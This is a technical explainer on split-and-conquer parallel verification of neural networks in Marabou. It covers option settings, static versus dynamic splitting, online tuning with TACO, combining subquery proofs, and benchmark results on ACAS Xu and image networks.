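
### Marabou's options and defaults

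Marabou's README lists a command-line option for each parameter, and `--snc` turns the mode on. The defaults in the table come from the documentation of Marabou's Python interface.

| Parameter | Option | Default | Meaning of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| N0 | `--initial-divides` | 0 | start with the whole query |
| T0 | `--initial-timeout` | 5 | 5 seconds |
| N | `--num-online-divides` | 2 | four pieces per timeout |
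| F | `--timeout-factor` | 1.5 | each budget is 50% longer |
| workers | `--num-workers` | 1 | one worker |

The defaults match the 2019 settings, not the 2020 ones. The mode is off by default. The Python documentation gives the default number of workers as 1 in one place and 4 in another, so setting the number explicitly is safer.

The two options for divides are easy to misread because they take exponents, so a value of n produces 2^n subqueries. The README's example sets both to 4 and describes this as four splits, but it creates 16 subqueries at the start and 16 more after each timeout. An older Marabou README described the same options as the number of subqueries, so a script written for an early version may now create far more subqueries than its author intended.

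To use the 2020 settings for an ACAS Xu query on eight processors, the options would be:

`--snc --initial-divides=3 --initial-timeout=30 --num-online-divides=2 --timeout-factor=1.5 --num-workers=8`

With 12 processors, an exponent of 4 is better than 3. No exponent gives exactly 12 subqueries, but 16 subqueries give every processor work from the start and 8 do not.

Some users choose quite different settings. Alberti (2022), in *Use vnncomp Marabou options by default (but multiple threads)*, set up CAISAR, a platform that runs several verifiers, with a value of 4 for both kinds of divide and an initial timeout of 0. The zero probably means no time limit, because a literal budget of zero would stay at zero when multiplied by 1.5, and no subquery would ever finish. In that case Marabou would split the query only once, into 16 parts, and the setting for later divides would have no effect.

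The README recommends split-and-conquer only for users with many threads. With fewer than about 30, it recommends running the whole query on every thread with a different random seed. This can help because Marabou's default search makes random choices, as Wu and colleagues explain in their description of version 2.0, so one thread may happen to finish much sooner than the others.

### Recognizing bad settings

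The number of open subqueries is a useful sign of whether a run is making progress. A call that finishes reduces it by 1, while a timeout increases it by N − 1. The number grows if more than 1/N of recent calls timed out (25% for N = 4) and shrinks if fewer did.

A high share of timeouts early in a run is not necessarily a problem. In the slowest example in the comparison of factors, the first 85 calls all time out and the next 256 all finish. But if nearly every call still times out after several rounds, there are two likely causes. The budget may be too short for the base solver to get past its start-up, in which case a longer T0 should help immediately. The other possibility is that the splits fix hardly any ReLUs, which often happens when a verifier splits the inputs of an image network. In that case, a longer budget only postpones the problem, and it is better to split on ReLUs.

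The opposite problem occurs when almost no subqueries time out but start-up takes up most of the CPU time. If a run creates 4,096 subqueries that each need 1 second to start and 0.2 seconds to solve, it uses about 4,900 CPU seconds, 83% of them on start-up. A run with this problem can usually be recognized because most calls finish after nearly the same short time, whichever part of the search space they cover. Reducing N0 or N or increasing T0 will produce fewer, larger subqueries. A verifier can also reduce the start-up time itself. Elsaleh and colleagues added a mechanism to Marabou that keeps the encoded network in the solver and replaces only the constraints that differ between queries.

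If most workers are idle while one or two subqueries run for a long time, the budgets are too long or N is too small. A user can confirm this by comparing the CPU time with the wall-clock time multiplied by the number of workers. In the worked example with four workers, the CPU time is 43.5 seconds and the product is 66 seconds, so the workers were busy for about two thirds of the run.

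## Splitting once or splitting repeatedly

Static splitting divides the query once, before solving starts, and lets every subquery run until it finishes. Cube-and-conquer originally worked this way. Split-and-conquer is dynamic, but Wu and colleagues point out that it becomes static if the first time budget is infinite, because no call times out and so no subquery is split again. The number of pieces per timeout and the growth factor then don't matter, so the only parameter left to choose is the size of the first partition. If the whole run is limited to one hour, a first budget of one hour has the same effect.

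### What each method gains and loses

A static run discards no work unless it reaches its time limit, because every call otherwise ends with an answer. It is also easier to reproduce, because the partition depends only on the query and the splitting rule, whereas the subqueries in a dynamic run with budgets in seconds can vary with the computer's speed. A user can save the list of subqueries, divide it among several machines, and rerun a single subquery if a machine fails.

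The main drawback of a static run is that one hard subquery can delay the answer. A finer partition doesn't reliably prevent this, because the verifier must choose the cuts before the hard part has been located. Suppose eight workers run 128 subqueries, of which 127 take 2 seconds each and one takes 400. If the hard one is last in the queue, it starts after 30 seconds and the run takes 430. The other seven workers are idle for nearly all of the run. Starting the hard subquery first would save only 30 seconds.

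Now suppose the algorithm splits a subquery into four when it times out. The first time limit is 30 seconds, the next is 45 seconds, and each piece takes a quarter as long to solve as the subquery it came from. The hard subquery times out, and so do its four pieces, which leaves the eight workers with 16 pieces that take 25 seconds each.

| | Wall-clock time | CPU time |
|---|---|---|
| static | 430 s | 654 s |
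| dynamic | 155 s | 864 s |

Splitting again uses about a third more CPU time but gives the answer almost three times as fast. If the pieces are nearly as hard as the original, though, the static run may finish first.

Haoze Wu, Clark Barrett and Nina Narodytska found an example of a single hard piece in the SAT-solving experiments for *Cubing for Tuning*. They split a formula into cubes and changed the solver's settings, which made most cubes faster to solve, but one cube took more than 1,000 seconds instead of less than 300. The total time rose from 1,390 seconds to 1,963, of which 166 were spent choosing the settings. They suspect that the solver reached this cube late, and suggest learning an order that puts hard cubes first.

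Dynamic splitting can also use feedback from the search, which static splitting can't because it makes all its cuts before the search starts. *Parallel SMT Solving via Dynamic Partitioning, Core-Guided Pruning, and Backbone Detection* (2026) describes a version of the SMT solver Z3 that uses this feedback to decide where to split and which parts to prune. This version did better than sequential Z3 and existing parallel frameworks on six kinds of problem from the 2025 SMT competition.

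### A direct comparison on network queries

*Cubing for Tuning* also compares the two methods on network queries, with Marabou as the base solver. Each run had eight cores, seven of them for workers, and a limit of one hour per query. The static method split each query into 4,096 subqueries in less than a second. The dynamic method was Marabou's split-and-conquer mode, starting with 16 subqueries and otherwise using default settings.

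The researchers used two sets of queries. The first set has 235 queries about whether a certain pattern of neuron activity guarantees a certain classification. A counterexample is an input that produces the pattern but gets a different classification. The second set has 259 queries about whether a robot steered by a neural network can get stuck in an endless loop.

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
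| activation patterns, solved out of 235 | 163 | 216 |
| robot navigation, solved out of 259 | 259 | 258 |
| robot navigation, reported total time | 93,764 s | 108,459 s |

For the activation patterns, the reported total for the static method is 1,206,538 seconds. That exceeds the 846,000 seconds of wall-clock time that 235 queries could take with a one-hour limit each, so it is probably CPU time summed over the cores. The extended version of the paper lists a time for every query, and the times for the solved ones add up to about 152,900 seconds, roughly an eighth of the reported total. (The same list shows 167 solved queries, not 163.) The dynamic method's times for solved queries add up to about 52,200 seconds, also roughly an eighth of its reported 420,312. In wall-clock time, the static method therefore averaged about 15 minutes per solved query and the dynamic method about 4.

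The dynamic method solved 61 activation-pattern queries on which the static method timed out, but the static method solved 12 on which the dynamic method timed out, including one in only 19 seconds.

On the robot navigation queries, the static method took less total time, although the dynamic method was slower on only 32 of the 259 queries. Those 32 included 13 of the 15 hard queries that took the static method more than 200 seconds. One of them took the dynamic method 2,344 seconds and the static method 708. The dynamic method also timed out on a query that the static method solved in 185 seconds, and its reported total appears to omit that query.

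Nearly all of these hard queries are UNSAT, so every discarded call adds to the work. That probably explains some of the difference. But the two methods also started with very different numbers of subqueries, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of splitting again.

On two of the robot navigation queries, the dynamic method returned SAT and every other configuration returned UNSAT. At least one configuration must be wrong on each query, so the counts of solved queries may include incorrect answers. Running the network on the reported counterexamples would show whether the SAT answers are right.

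### Why brief attempts find counterexamples sooner

The large difference on the activation patterns comes from the order of the search. All the answers in that set were SAT, so one subquery with an easy counterexample was enough to settle a query. In the static method, each worker finished one subquery before starting another, so all seven could spend most of the hour on subqueries with no counterexample.

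Suppose that 40 of the 4,096 subqueries contain a counterexample that the solver finds within 5 seconds, and that each of the others takes 600 seconds to refute. In a random order, the first of the 40 is at about position 100 on average. Seven workers that finish every subquery take about 2.4 hours to reach it. With a 5-second timeout per subquery, they take about 70 seconds.

Split-and-conquer also makes brief attempts first. One activation-pattern query took the static method 3,006 seconds and the dynamic method 0.7.

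A verifier can make brief attempts without splitting again by keeping the 4,096 subqueries fixed, trying each one for a few seconds, and then returning to the unfinished ones with a longer time limit. The result on the activation patterns is therefore stronger evidence for short first attempts than for repeated splitting. Short attempts don't have this benefit on an UNSAT query.

### Using some subqueries to tune the solver for the rest

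The comparison was a baseline for the researchers' own method, TACO (Tuning Algorithm Configuration Online). A solver has many settings, and the best ones vary from query to query. Developers usually choose settings by testing them on similar problems, which may not exist for a new network. TACO instead tests them on subqueries of the query itself.

For Marabou, the researchers let TACO vary two settings. The first is how often the base solver splits on a ReLU when it is also splitting inputs, which can be every tenth split (the default), every fifth, every second or every split. The second is the rule for choosing the ReLU, which can be pseudo-impact (the default), BaBSR or polarity. Together the settings give 12 combinations.

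TACO first needs suitable subqueries. Very easy ones take about the same effort under every combination, so they can't show which is best, while very hard ones take too long to solve repeatedly. TACO measures effort by the number of decisions, meaning case splits inside the search, and collects subqueries that take between 10 and 50. It works as follows:

1. Take an unsolved subquery and a random combination of settings, and run the solver for at most 50 decisions.
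2. If the answer is SAT, stop and report that the original query is SAT.
3. If the answer is UNSAT, the subquery is finished. If it took at least 10 decisions, also keep a copy for tuning.
4. If the solver reaches the limit, split the subquery into eight pieces and add them to the unsolved ones. To avoid unnecessary splitting, the program delays this step until it has tried every other subquery.
5. Repeat until there are 30 subqueries for tuning. If no unsolved subqueries remain before then, report that the original query is UNSAT.

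Collection is therefore also a form of solving. Most of its calls do work that would have to be done anyway, and the main waste comes from calls that reach the limit.

A limit on decisions doesn't depend on the speed of the computer. It also guarantees that the collection step finishes, even though the limit never grows, provided that the splits eventually fix every ReLU. A subquery with no undecided ReLUs needs no decisions, so it can't exceed this limit, but it could still exceed a fixed time limit. If the verifier starts by splitting only the inputs, it must eventually switch to splitting ReLUs for this guarantee to hold.

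Next, TACO looks for the combination that solves the 30 subqueries with the fewest decisions in total. If a combination fails to solve a subquery within the limit, that subquery counts as twice the limit, or 100 decisions. TACO starts from the best of the default and the five combinations that change one setting, then repeatedly proposes another at random. It always accepts a proposal that is at least as good as the current combination. It accepts a worse one with probability

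exp(−β × increase in decisions),

where β controls how reluctant it is. With β = 0.01, a proposal that raises the total from 600 to 700 has a 37% chance. Accepting a worse combination now and then keeps the search from getting stuck. This matters more for SAT solving, where the researchers allowed 349 combinations. With 12, TACO could simply test them all, which would take 360 short calls.

If the best combination is not the default, TACO validates it on 15 other subqueries, chosen because the new combination solves them in 50 to 100 decisions. If the new combination needs fewer decisions than the default, TACO uses it for all remaining subqueries. Otherwise, TACO tries the new combination on each remaining subquery for a limited number of decisions and then falls back to the default. The test is somewhat biased toward the new combination because it only includes subqueries which that combination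 can solve within the chosen range.

Even so, validation can prevent serious mistakes. On one SAT-solving problem, the researchers tuned on a single cube with ten random seeds. Two seeds led to settings that worked badly on the rest of the problem. With validation, TACO rejected these settings and was no slower than the untuned solver, while without validation it was much slower.

### What tuning achieved

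TACO solved 216 of the 235 activation-pattern queries, as many as the dynamic method and 53 more than reported for the static method. Tuning did not contribute to this result, because TACO did not find a new combination for any of these queries. It solved 192 of the 216 while it was still collecting subqueries, each within 133 seconds. Many of these answers probably came from the original 4,096 subqueries, because TACO delays further splitting until it has tried them all.

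TACO and the dynamic method together showed that 230 of the 235 queries are SAT, so almost none of the patterns guarantees a particular classification. Earlier research had found a statistical link between these patterns and particular classifications.

(TACO's reported total for this set, 33,606 seconds, is wall-clock time. Dividing the static method's 1,206,538 seconds by it would suggest a 36-fold speedup, but the two totals measure different things and cover different numbers of queries.)

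The robot navigation queries are a better test of tuning. TACO solved all 259 and reduced the reported total by 29%, from 93,764 to 66,532 seconds. It found a new combination for 53 queries, and the total for those fell by 44%, from 46,761 to 26,161 seconds. Wall-clock time fell less, by about 16% on the whole set and 34% on the 53 queries.

TACO increased the wall-clock time of 32 of the 53 queries and reduced it for the other 21. Collecting subqueries and tuning typically took 15 to 30 seconds, which is a lot for a query that would otherwise finish in less than a minute. Of the 19 queries that had taken the static method more than 100 seconds, 18 got faster, one from 708 to 148 seconds. The exception went from 117 to 455 seconds even though its new combination had passed validation. Of the other 34 queries, only three got faster. Tuning therefore seems worthwhile mainly for queries that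 take at least a few minutes.

### Less input splitting on networks with few inputs

All 53 new combinations split inputs less often than the default, and 45 of them did not split inputs at all. The usual advice would favor input splitting here because the networks have at most 20 inputs. The researchers conclude that there may be no single best strategy, even for queries from the same source.

None of the 12 combinations splits inputs more often than the default, so tuning could only reduce input splitting or leave it unchanged. The result also concerns only splits inside the base solver, after the verifier has already divided the query into 4,096 parts, so it doesn't show that ReLU splitting would have been better for the first partition too. Reaching 4,096 parts by halving takes 12 splits in a row. If those splits cut the inputs, they may have provided most of the benefit of input splitting,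 leaving ReLU splits as the better choice for what remained.

The size of the gains still suggests that users should test the default on long runs. A simple test is to solve a few moderately difficult subqueries both with and without input splitting, then use the faster setting for the rest.

### Splitting on a single core

The researchers also ran TACO with one worker and compared it with Marabou's ordinary sequential mode, allowing four hours per query. TACO solved 209 of the activation-pattern queries, and the ordinary mode solved 113. TACO solved all 259 robot navigation queries in 104,182 seconds, while the ordinary mode solved 258 in 243,271 seconds. Both used one core, so these gains come from the order of the search and the choice of settings.

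The ordinary mode was often faster on easy queries. It solved many robot navigation queries in less than a tenth of a second, and one of these took TACO 536 seconds. Running the whole query for a few seconds before splitting it would avoid most of these slowdowns. Marabou's split-and-conquer mode already does this by default.

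## Running the subqueries and combining their answers

To run split-and-conquer in parallel on a single machine, the workers need a shared queue and a count of the open subqueries.

### What a worker receives

All the subqueries share the same network and property, so a job only has to specify how its subquery differs from the original query. Each job contains the input limits, any phase assumptions and the time budget. It also contains identifiers for the subquery and its parent, which make it possible to check the run later.

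These jobs take little data to describe. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, but a subquery made by cutting its inputs needs only ten numbers: a lower and an upper limit for each of the five inputs. That number stays the same however many cuts came before. Phase assumptions add little data, because Marabou stores each one as a bound on a single variable.

Each worker needs its own copy of everything that changes during the search, including the current bounds, the simplex table and the list of case splits. The weights don't change, so threads in one process can share one copy, but separate machines must each load their own. When a worker tightens the bounds for a new subquery, it can start from the parent's bounds, which remain valid.

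When a solver inherits conflicts, each job must also list the earlier queries whose conflicts it may use. Elsaleh and colleagues keep all recorded conflicts in a pool, filed under the query that produced them, and the solver loads only those from the listed queries.

Memory use grows with the number of workers. For their main experiments, Wu and colleagues allocated 8 GB to the sequential solver and 64 GB to runs on eight cores, which is 8 GB per core in both cases. A user who starts 32 workers on a 64 GB machine leaves only 2 GB for each.

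### Stopping the other workers

When one worker finds a counterexample, the others can stop. To allow this, solvers commonly check a shared flag at regular points in their search. A solver in the middle of a long linear program won't check the flag until it finishes that step. Killing the process is faster, but the program must save the counterexample first.

Running the counterexample through the network before stopping the other workers is also worthwhile. This takes one forward pass, and if the counterexample turns out to be wrong, they haven't lost their progress.

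The solver can report UNSAT only when the count of open subqueries reaches zero, so the order in which workers update the count matters. Suppose the last open subquery times out and is split into four. If its worker first subtracts 1 and then adds 4, the count is briefly zero, and another worker that reads it then will report UNSAT while four subqueries remain unsolved. The worker should make both changes in one step, raising the count from 1 to 4.

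None of this applies to Marabou's other parallel mode, in which every worker runs the whole query with a different random seed. The first SAT or UNSAT answer settles the query, and a crashed worker does no harm as long as another one finishes. In split-and-conquer, however, each worker may hold the only copy of its part of the search space.

### Timeouts, crashes and "unknown" answers

Only an UNSAT answer closes a subquery without settling the whole query. Most other outcomes establish nothing, and the subquery has to stay open.

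| Outcome | What to do with the subquery |
|---|---|
| UNSAT | close it |
| SAT, confirmed by running the network | report SAT for the original query and stop |
| SAT, but the network's output doesn't confirm it | keep it open and try another solver or stricter numerical settings |
| timeout | split it, with a longer budget for each piece |
| out of memory | run it again with fewer workers, or split it |
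| crash or lost machine | run it again |
| "unknown" | split it or try another solver |

The pseudocode that Wu and colleagues published handles SAT and timeouts, and does nothing for any other result because it was written for a solver whose only other result is UNSAT. If a programmer copies it literally but uses a solver that can also return "error" or "unknown", the program will drop the subqueries with those results and may report UNSAT for a query that has a solution. A safer program closes a subquery only on an explicit UNSAT and puts it back in the queue after any unexpected result.

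Splitting a query doesn't fix every memory failure. If the solver runs out of memory while loading the network, each subquery will fail in the same way, because it contains the same network. If memory use grows during the search, a smaller subquery may fit in memory.

Some subqueries fail however often the program retries them. If even one of 4,096 is unsolved when time runs out, the answer for the original query is "unknown". If the splits cut input ranges, the other 4,095 results still prove the property everywhere except in one box, which the user can report or test more closely. After ReLU splits, the unsolved part is a set of phase assumptions, which is much harder to interpret.

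Competition scoring also discourages guessing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for a timeout, error or "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer, so one wrong UNSAT cancels 15 correct results.

### Checking a finished run

A log that records every subquery, its parent, its constraints and its result is enough for the following checks:

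1. The original query has the right network, input region and forbidden output. If the property needed several queries, such as nine for a digit classifier, each one has its own complete run.
2. Every subquery ends in one of two ways: the solver returned UNSAT, or the program split it.
3. For every split, all of the pieces appear in the log.
4. The pieces cover their parent. For a cut in an input range, the two new ranges meet or overlap, their outer ends match the parent's range, and the other limits are unchanged. For a ReLU split, one piece has the active phase and the other has the inactive phase.
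5. For a SAT answer, the reported input lies in the original region, and the network produces the forbidden output when a separate program runs it on that input.

Checks 2 to 4 are for UNSAT answers. Counting the results first can quickly reveal missing subqueries. If the run started with N0 subqueries and split t of them into N pieces each after timeouts, the log should contain N0 + (N − 1) × t UNSAT results. With N0 = 4, N = 4 and two timeouts, the total is 10. The fourth check is still necessary because the count can't detect a gap between two ranges. Gaps can arise if the program calculates or rounds the cut point separately for each half. Storing the same number in both halves avoids this.

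The fifth check only requires the input to lie in the original region, because an input there is still a counterexample to the property even if rounding puts it slightly outside its own subquery. The program also has to translate the solver's values back into network inputs correctly. Marabou's preprocessor merges variables that are always equal and removes constants, which changes how the variables are numbered, so Wu and colleagues keep a map from the old numbers to the new ones.

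The 2025 competition used a similar check. Some tools reported no outputs for their counterexamples, or outputs that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. The organizers ignored all reported outputs and computed their own from the inputs. When tools disagreed, a SAT answer counted as correct only if the tool supplied a valid counterexample.

No such test exists for an UNSAT answer. The checks on the log show only that the subqueries cover the original query. To show that its answer to each subquery is correct, the solver has to produce a proof.

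### gg-Marabou: running subqueries in the cloud

A shared queue in memory limits a run to one machine. To use more workers, Wu and colleagues built gg-Marabou on gg, a platform for running many small programs in parallel. The user describes a computation as a graph of tasks. Each task is a program that reads and writes files and may depend on the output of other tasks.

In gg-Marabou, each task runs the base solver on one subquery with a timeout. If the solver finishes, the task returns the answer. If it times out, the task extends the graph by returning new tasks for the pieces of its subquery. The platform runs these to get the original task's answer. The graph replaces the queue, but the splitting rule and growing budgets are the same as before.

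The platform can run the tasks as processes on the user's computer or on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs without renting whole machines. With equal numbers of workers, both versions performed about as well as Marabou's ordinary threads.

Services of this kind, called serverless, can provide a thousand workers within seconds and bill for fractions of a second of processor time, according to Ozdemir, Wu and Barrett (2021) in *SAT Solving in the Serverless Cloud*. This suits split-and-conquer, in which the number of subqueries rises and falls during a run. On a rented cluster, the user also pays for workers that are idle while the last hard subquery is being solved.

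In return, the service restricts each program's network access and running time. Ozdemir and colleagues give 15 minutes as an example of the time limit, and consider the service unsuitable for running many solvers on the whole problem. Independent subqueries suit it better because they are smaller and don't need to communicate.

Split-and-conquer is guaranteed to finish eventually only if its budgets can keep growing, and the 15-minute time limit stops that growth. With a first budget of 5 seconds and a growth factor of 1.5, the budget is 649 seconds after 12 timeouts in a row and would be 973 seconds after 13, which exceeds the limit. From then on, the run finishes only if further splits make every subquery solvable within the limit. Few runs should get that far, but a larger first budget or growth factor reaches the limit after fewer timeouts.

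### Combining proofs

A proof of UNSAT lets a separate program check the solver's reasoning. In a parallel run, each subquery has its own proof, but together these proofs don't show that the original query is UNSAT. *Proof-Stitch* (Nair, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2022) points out that the subqueries may not cover the whole original query even if every proof is valid, and that a fault in a distributed system can truncate or lose a proof.

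One tool merges the proofs from a divided SAT problem into a single proof. Each proof is a list of clauses that a checker can justify one at a time, ending with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. Suppose the solver split on a variable x. The tool adds ¬x to every clause in the proof for the half where x is true, so that proof now ends with ¬x. It adds x to every clause in the proof for the other half, which then ends with x. Since x and ¬x can't both hold, the empty clause follows for the whole formula. This last step requires the proofs for both halves. If the splits form a tree, the tool merges the deepest pairs first and works upward.

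Checking the merged proof can take much longer than solving the problem. Nair and colleagues used six competition formulas that Paracooba had solved in under a minute each. Checking the merged proofs took 163 to 1,370 seconds. Trimming unnecessary clauses from the proofs reduced this to between 36 and 272 seconds, but merging and trimming took 201 to 836 seconds. On harder formulas, the checker did not validate the merged proof within 24 hours.

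Marabou can write proofs for network queries, but only in sequential mode. *Marabou Tutorial*, a set of slides from 2026, still lists the proof option as incompatible with split-and-conquer. PICID, which Isac and colleagues first presented in 2025 and revised in 2026, extends Marabou to produce a single proof from a parallel run:

1. PICID preprocesses the query once, before any worker starts.
2. It splits the query into subqueries and puts them in a shared queue.
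3. For each subquery, a worker starts a new SAT solver with that subquery's assumptions and a new proof writer. All the proof writers add their steps to the same file.
4. If any subquery is SAT, PICID reports SAT and deletes the proof file.
5. If all of them are UNSAT, one worker adds the final steps, which derive UNSAT for the original query from the results for the subqueries.

The shared preprocessing keeps the proofs compatible. PICID represents the phase of each ReLU as a Boolean variable. If each worker simplified its own subquery first, the same variable might stand for different ReLUs in two proofs, and the final steps would combine statements about different ReLUs as if they were the same.

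A small network from the paper shows what these final steps do. It has three inputs between 0 and 1, and its output is

o = ReLU(2i2 + i3) − ReLU(i1 − i2).

Outputs of −2 or less are forbidden. The input to the first ReLU is never negative, so only the second ReLU needs a split. If it is inactive, it outputs 0 and o is at least 0. If it is active, o equals 3i2 + i3 − i1, which is at least −1. Since neither case allows a forbidden output, the proof for the active case shows that i1 − i2 can't be 0 or more, and the proof for the inactive case shows that it must be 0 or more. The final step derives a contradiction from these two statements, just as *Proof-Stitch* does from x and ¬x.

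PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Carcara, an independent checker, verifies them with exact arithmetic, so it can detect rounding errors in the solver. When the solver detects numerical instability in its calculations, it leaves a marked hole in the proof. This happened in one query that PICID wrongly reported as UNSAT, and the holes showed which parts of the search might be wrong. The proofs don't cover preprocessing, so the checker wouldn't find an error there, even though it would affect every subquery.

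As Isac and colleagues describe it, PICID splits the query only once. Workers take subqueries until the queue is empty, and the description includes no time budgets or further splitting after a timeout. One hard subquery can therefore delay the whole run, as in any static method. PICID uses Marabou's split-and-conquer code, so repeated splitting may be possible, but the proof would then need a combining step for every additional split. Proof steps written for a subquery that timed out would also stay in the shared file, where they might contribute nothing to the proof.

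### What the workers don't share

Independent workers often repeat each other's reasoning. Suppose some combination of ReLU phases is impossible throughout the original region, and proving this takes 2 seconds. If 4,096 subqueries each prove it, they use 8,192 CPU seconds, or about 17 minutes of wall-clock time on eight workers.

In PICID, this repetition also makes the proof longer. Carcara took longer to check proofs from parallel runs than from sequential ones, and Isac and colleagues suspect the separately written parts are the cause. They propose letting workers share learned clauses together with their proofs. Currently, even a single worker doesn't reuse clauses from one subquery in the next, because each subquery starts with a new SAT solver.

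As with inherited conflicts, a clause from one subquery may not hold in another. Suppose the verifier splits on ReLU 1, and the worker with the active phase proves that ReLUs 5 and 8 can't both be active. If the proof doesn't use the phase of ReLU 1, the clause also holds in the other subquery. If the proof does use it, the clause needs the added condition "or ReLU 1 is inactive" to be valid elsewhere. The other subquery already satisfies that condition, so the extended clause is of no use there.

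PICID may be well suited to telling these cases apart because it learns clauses by analyzing the proof of each contradiction and keeping only the assumptions the proof depends on. After input splitting, it would also have to determine whether the proof used the narrower input limits.

SAT researchers have compromised by sharing learned clauses among only some subproblems. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) divides a problem into a million cubes and then divides each again, producing billions of smaller cubes. One solver works through all the small cubes from the same large cube in sequence, keeping its learned clauses. Different solvers handle different large cubes in parallel, without communicating. A network verifier could group neighboring subqueries in the same way, but larger groups would leave fewer independent jobs for the other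 workers.

The amount of data is unlikely to be an obstacle to sharing conflicts. In the spacecraft docking tests by Elsaleh and colleagues, the solver recorded an average of about eight conflicts, each a short list of ReLU phases. Threads on one machine could exchange these easily. On a serverless platform, a running task has few ways to receive them, so the simplest approach would be to include them in the input files of new tasks after a timeout.

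## Measured gains on ACAS Xu and image networks

A verifier can run faster with more processors and still be slower than a different verifier. When Marabou's developers compared its first parallel mode with ReluVal in 2019, Marabou gained more from extra cores but was faster than ReluVal on average only at 64 cores. A reported gain depends on the number of cores, the choice of queries and the solver used for comparison.

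### Eight cores against one

In 2020, Wu and colleagues ran the main test of split-and-conquer on 680 queries, with a limit of one hour each. Of these, 180 came from ACAS Xu. Another 200 concerned the two taxiway networks, called TinyTaxiNet, which estimate an aircraft's distance from the centerline from a small camera image. These queries tested whether slight changes to the pixels could raise the estimate by 3 or 9 meters. The other 300 concerned networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested whether slight changes to an image could make a network misread it as one particular wrong digit.

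Marabou's sequential mode had one core per query, while the parallel configurations had eight. The table shows the number of solved queries as SAT/UNSAT.

| | ACAS Xu (180) | TinyTaxiNet (200) | MNIST (300) | All (680) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sequential, 1 core | 40 / 101 | 34 / 141 | 11 / 140 | 85 / 382 |
| input splitting, 8 cores | 45 / 130 | 34 / 110 | 19 / 78 | 98 / 318 |
| ReLU splitting, 8 cores | 45 / 125 | 34 / 147 | 22 / 181 | 101 / 453 |
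| best combination, 8 cores | 45 / 131 | 35 / 149 | 29 / 185 | 109 / 465 |
| Neurify, 8 cores | 39 / 133 | 35 / 146 | 27 / 153 | 101 / 432 |

Later verifiers have solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries and found that 45 are SAT and 135 are UNSAT. The sequential solver left 34 of the UNSAT queries unsolved, while input splitting left five.

On the image networks, input splitting on eight cores solved 241 queries, while a single core without splitting solved 326. Input splitting did worse despite having up to eight times as much CPU time per query, because narrowing the range of one pixel rarely fixes a ReLU as active or inactive. The drop was entirely in UNSAT queries. On the SAT queries for MNIST, input splitting solved 19, compared with 11 without it, probably because even a poor partition starts the search in several places at once.

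ReLU splitting accounts for most of the improvement, raising the total from 467 solved queries to 554. The best combination solved 574 by splitting inputs on ACAS Xu and ReLUs on the image networks, and by adding the direction heuristic and iterative propagation. Choosing the type of split to suit the network added 5 queries, and the other two techniques together added 15. Differences this small could partly be chance. On the SAT queries for MNIST, for example, iterative propagation reduced the number solved from 22 to 20 without the direction heuristic, but raised it from 26 to 29 when the heuristic was used.

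The table is a good guide for someone with one hard query and eight idle cores. With 180 queries, the same machine could instead run eight sequential solvers at once, each on a different query. If every unsolved ACAS Xu query used its full hour, the sequential runs took about 60 core-hours, or 7.5 hours on eight cores. Input splitting took about 20 hours on eight cores and solved 34 more queries. It therefore makes sense to run every query sequentially with a short time limit first, then split only the unsolved ones.

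### Why time totals don't give a speedup

Wu and colleagues also report the total time each configuration spent on the queries it solved. For the UNSAT queries on MNIST, the total is 64,418 seconds for the sequential solver and 27,134 for input splitting. Input splitting solved 62 fewer queries, and its total is low because it omits the hour spent on each failure. The 2.4-fold difference therefore does not show that splitting made the solver faster.

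The totals can also mislead in the opposite direction. For the SAT queries on MNIST, the sequential solver took 2,349 seconds in total and input splitting took 13,032. This makes splitting look more than five times slower, although it solved eight more queries.

One remedy is to count each unsolved query as taking the full hour. The totals for all 300 MNIST queries are about 603,000 seconds for the sequential solver, 771,000 for input splitting and 412,000 for ReLU splitting. This puts the methods in the right order, but the ratios depend on the time limit, because a query that would have needed ten hours counts as one hour.

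Another option is to compare times only on queries that both methods solved. This measures the actual speedup, but only on queries that the weaker method could solve.

The totals sometimes give a lower limit on the speedup. Input splitting solved all 45 SAT queries on ACAS Xu in 4,884 seconds, while the sequential solver solved 40 of them in 17,224 seconds. Input splitting can't have taken more than 4,884 seconds on those 40, so it was at least 3.5 times as fast on them overall. This reasoning works only if the faster method solved every query the slower one solved.

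### Neurify

Neurify also runs in parallel and had the same eight cores. It solved 533 queries, 41 fewer than Marabou's best combination, but was far faster on the UNSAT queries for ACAS Xu. It solved 133 of them in 1,438 seconds, about 11 seconds each, while Marabou solved 131 in 53,717 seconds, about 410 seconds each.

The two solvers can be compared here because the sets of queries they solved overlap so much. Neurify failed to solve only two of the 135 UNSAT queries, so Marabou solved at most two that Neurify didn't. Even if those two took Marabou an hour each, it spent at least 46,500 seconds on the rest. Neurify was therefore at least 32 times as fast overall on the queries that both solved, while dividing work perfectly among eight cores would make a solver only eight times as fast.

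Neurify solved 39 of the SAT queries for ACAS Xu, and Marabou solved 45. Neurify looks for counterexamples by testing random points in each region, so it can miss those that occupy only a tiny part of it. Neurify also solved fewer UNSAT queries on MNIST. Wu and colleagues explain that its symbolic bounds take more computation and become less effective in deeper networks with many inputs.

They also calculated how many queries would be solved if a user could always pick the fastest solver for each one. Adding Neurify to the Marabou configurations significantly increased that number, so the two tools have different strengths. In practice, users don't know in advance which will be faster, and running both at once would take 16 cores or leave each with four instead of eight.

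### From 4 workers to 1,000

To test the algorithm at a larger scale, Wu and colleagues ran gg-Marabou on Amazon's cloud service with 4 to 1,000 workers. They used five of the hardest UNSAT queries from ACAS Xu that Marabou could solve within two hours on four cores. The algorithm split inputs and started with a budget of 5 seconds. Because network delays vary, they ran each query three times and took the median.

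On logarithmic axes, the average time fell at a steady rate up to more than a hundred workers, meaning that each doubling of the workers divided the time by the same factor. That factor is 2 only if the scaling is perfect. The improvement slowed only when the runs were down to a few minutes.

The time budgets help explain why the improvement slows. A subquery that appears only after seven timeouts in a row can't start until at least 161 seconds have passed, however many workers are free, because the seven earlier budgets (5, 7.5, 11.25 seconds and so on) add up to that total.

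The researchers also increased the number of pieces per timeout as they added workers, so runs with different numbers of workers solved different sets of subqueries. The experiment therefore measures how well the algorithm scales when its settings are adjusted to the machine, and it might scale less well with fixed settings.

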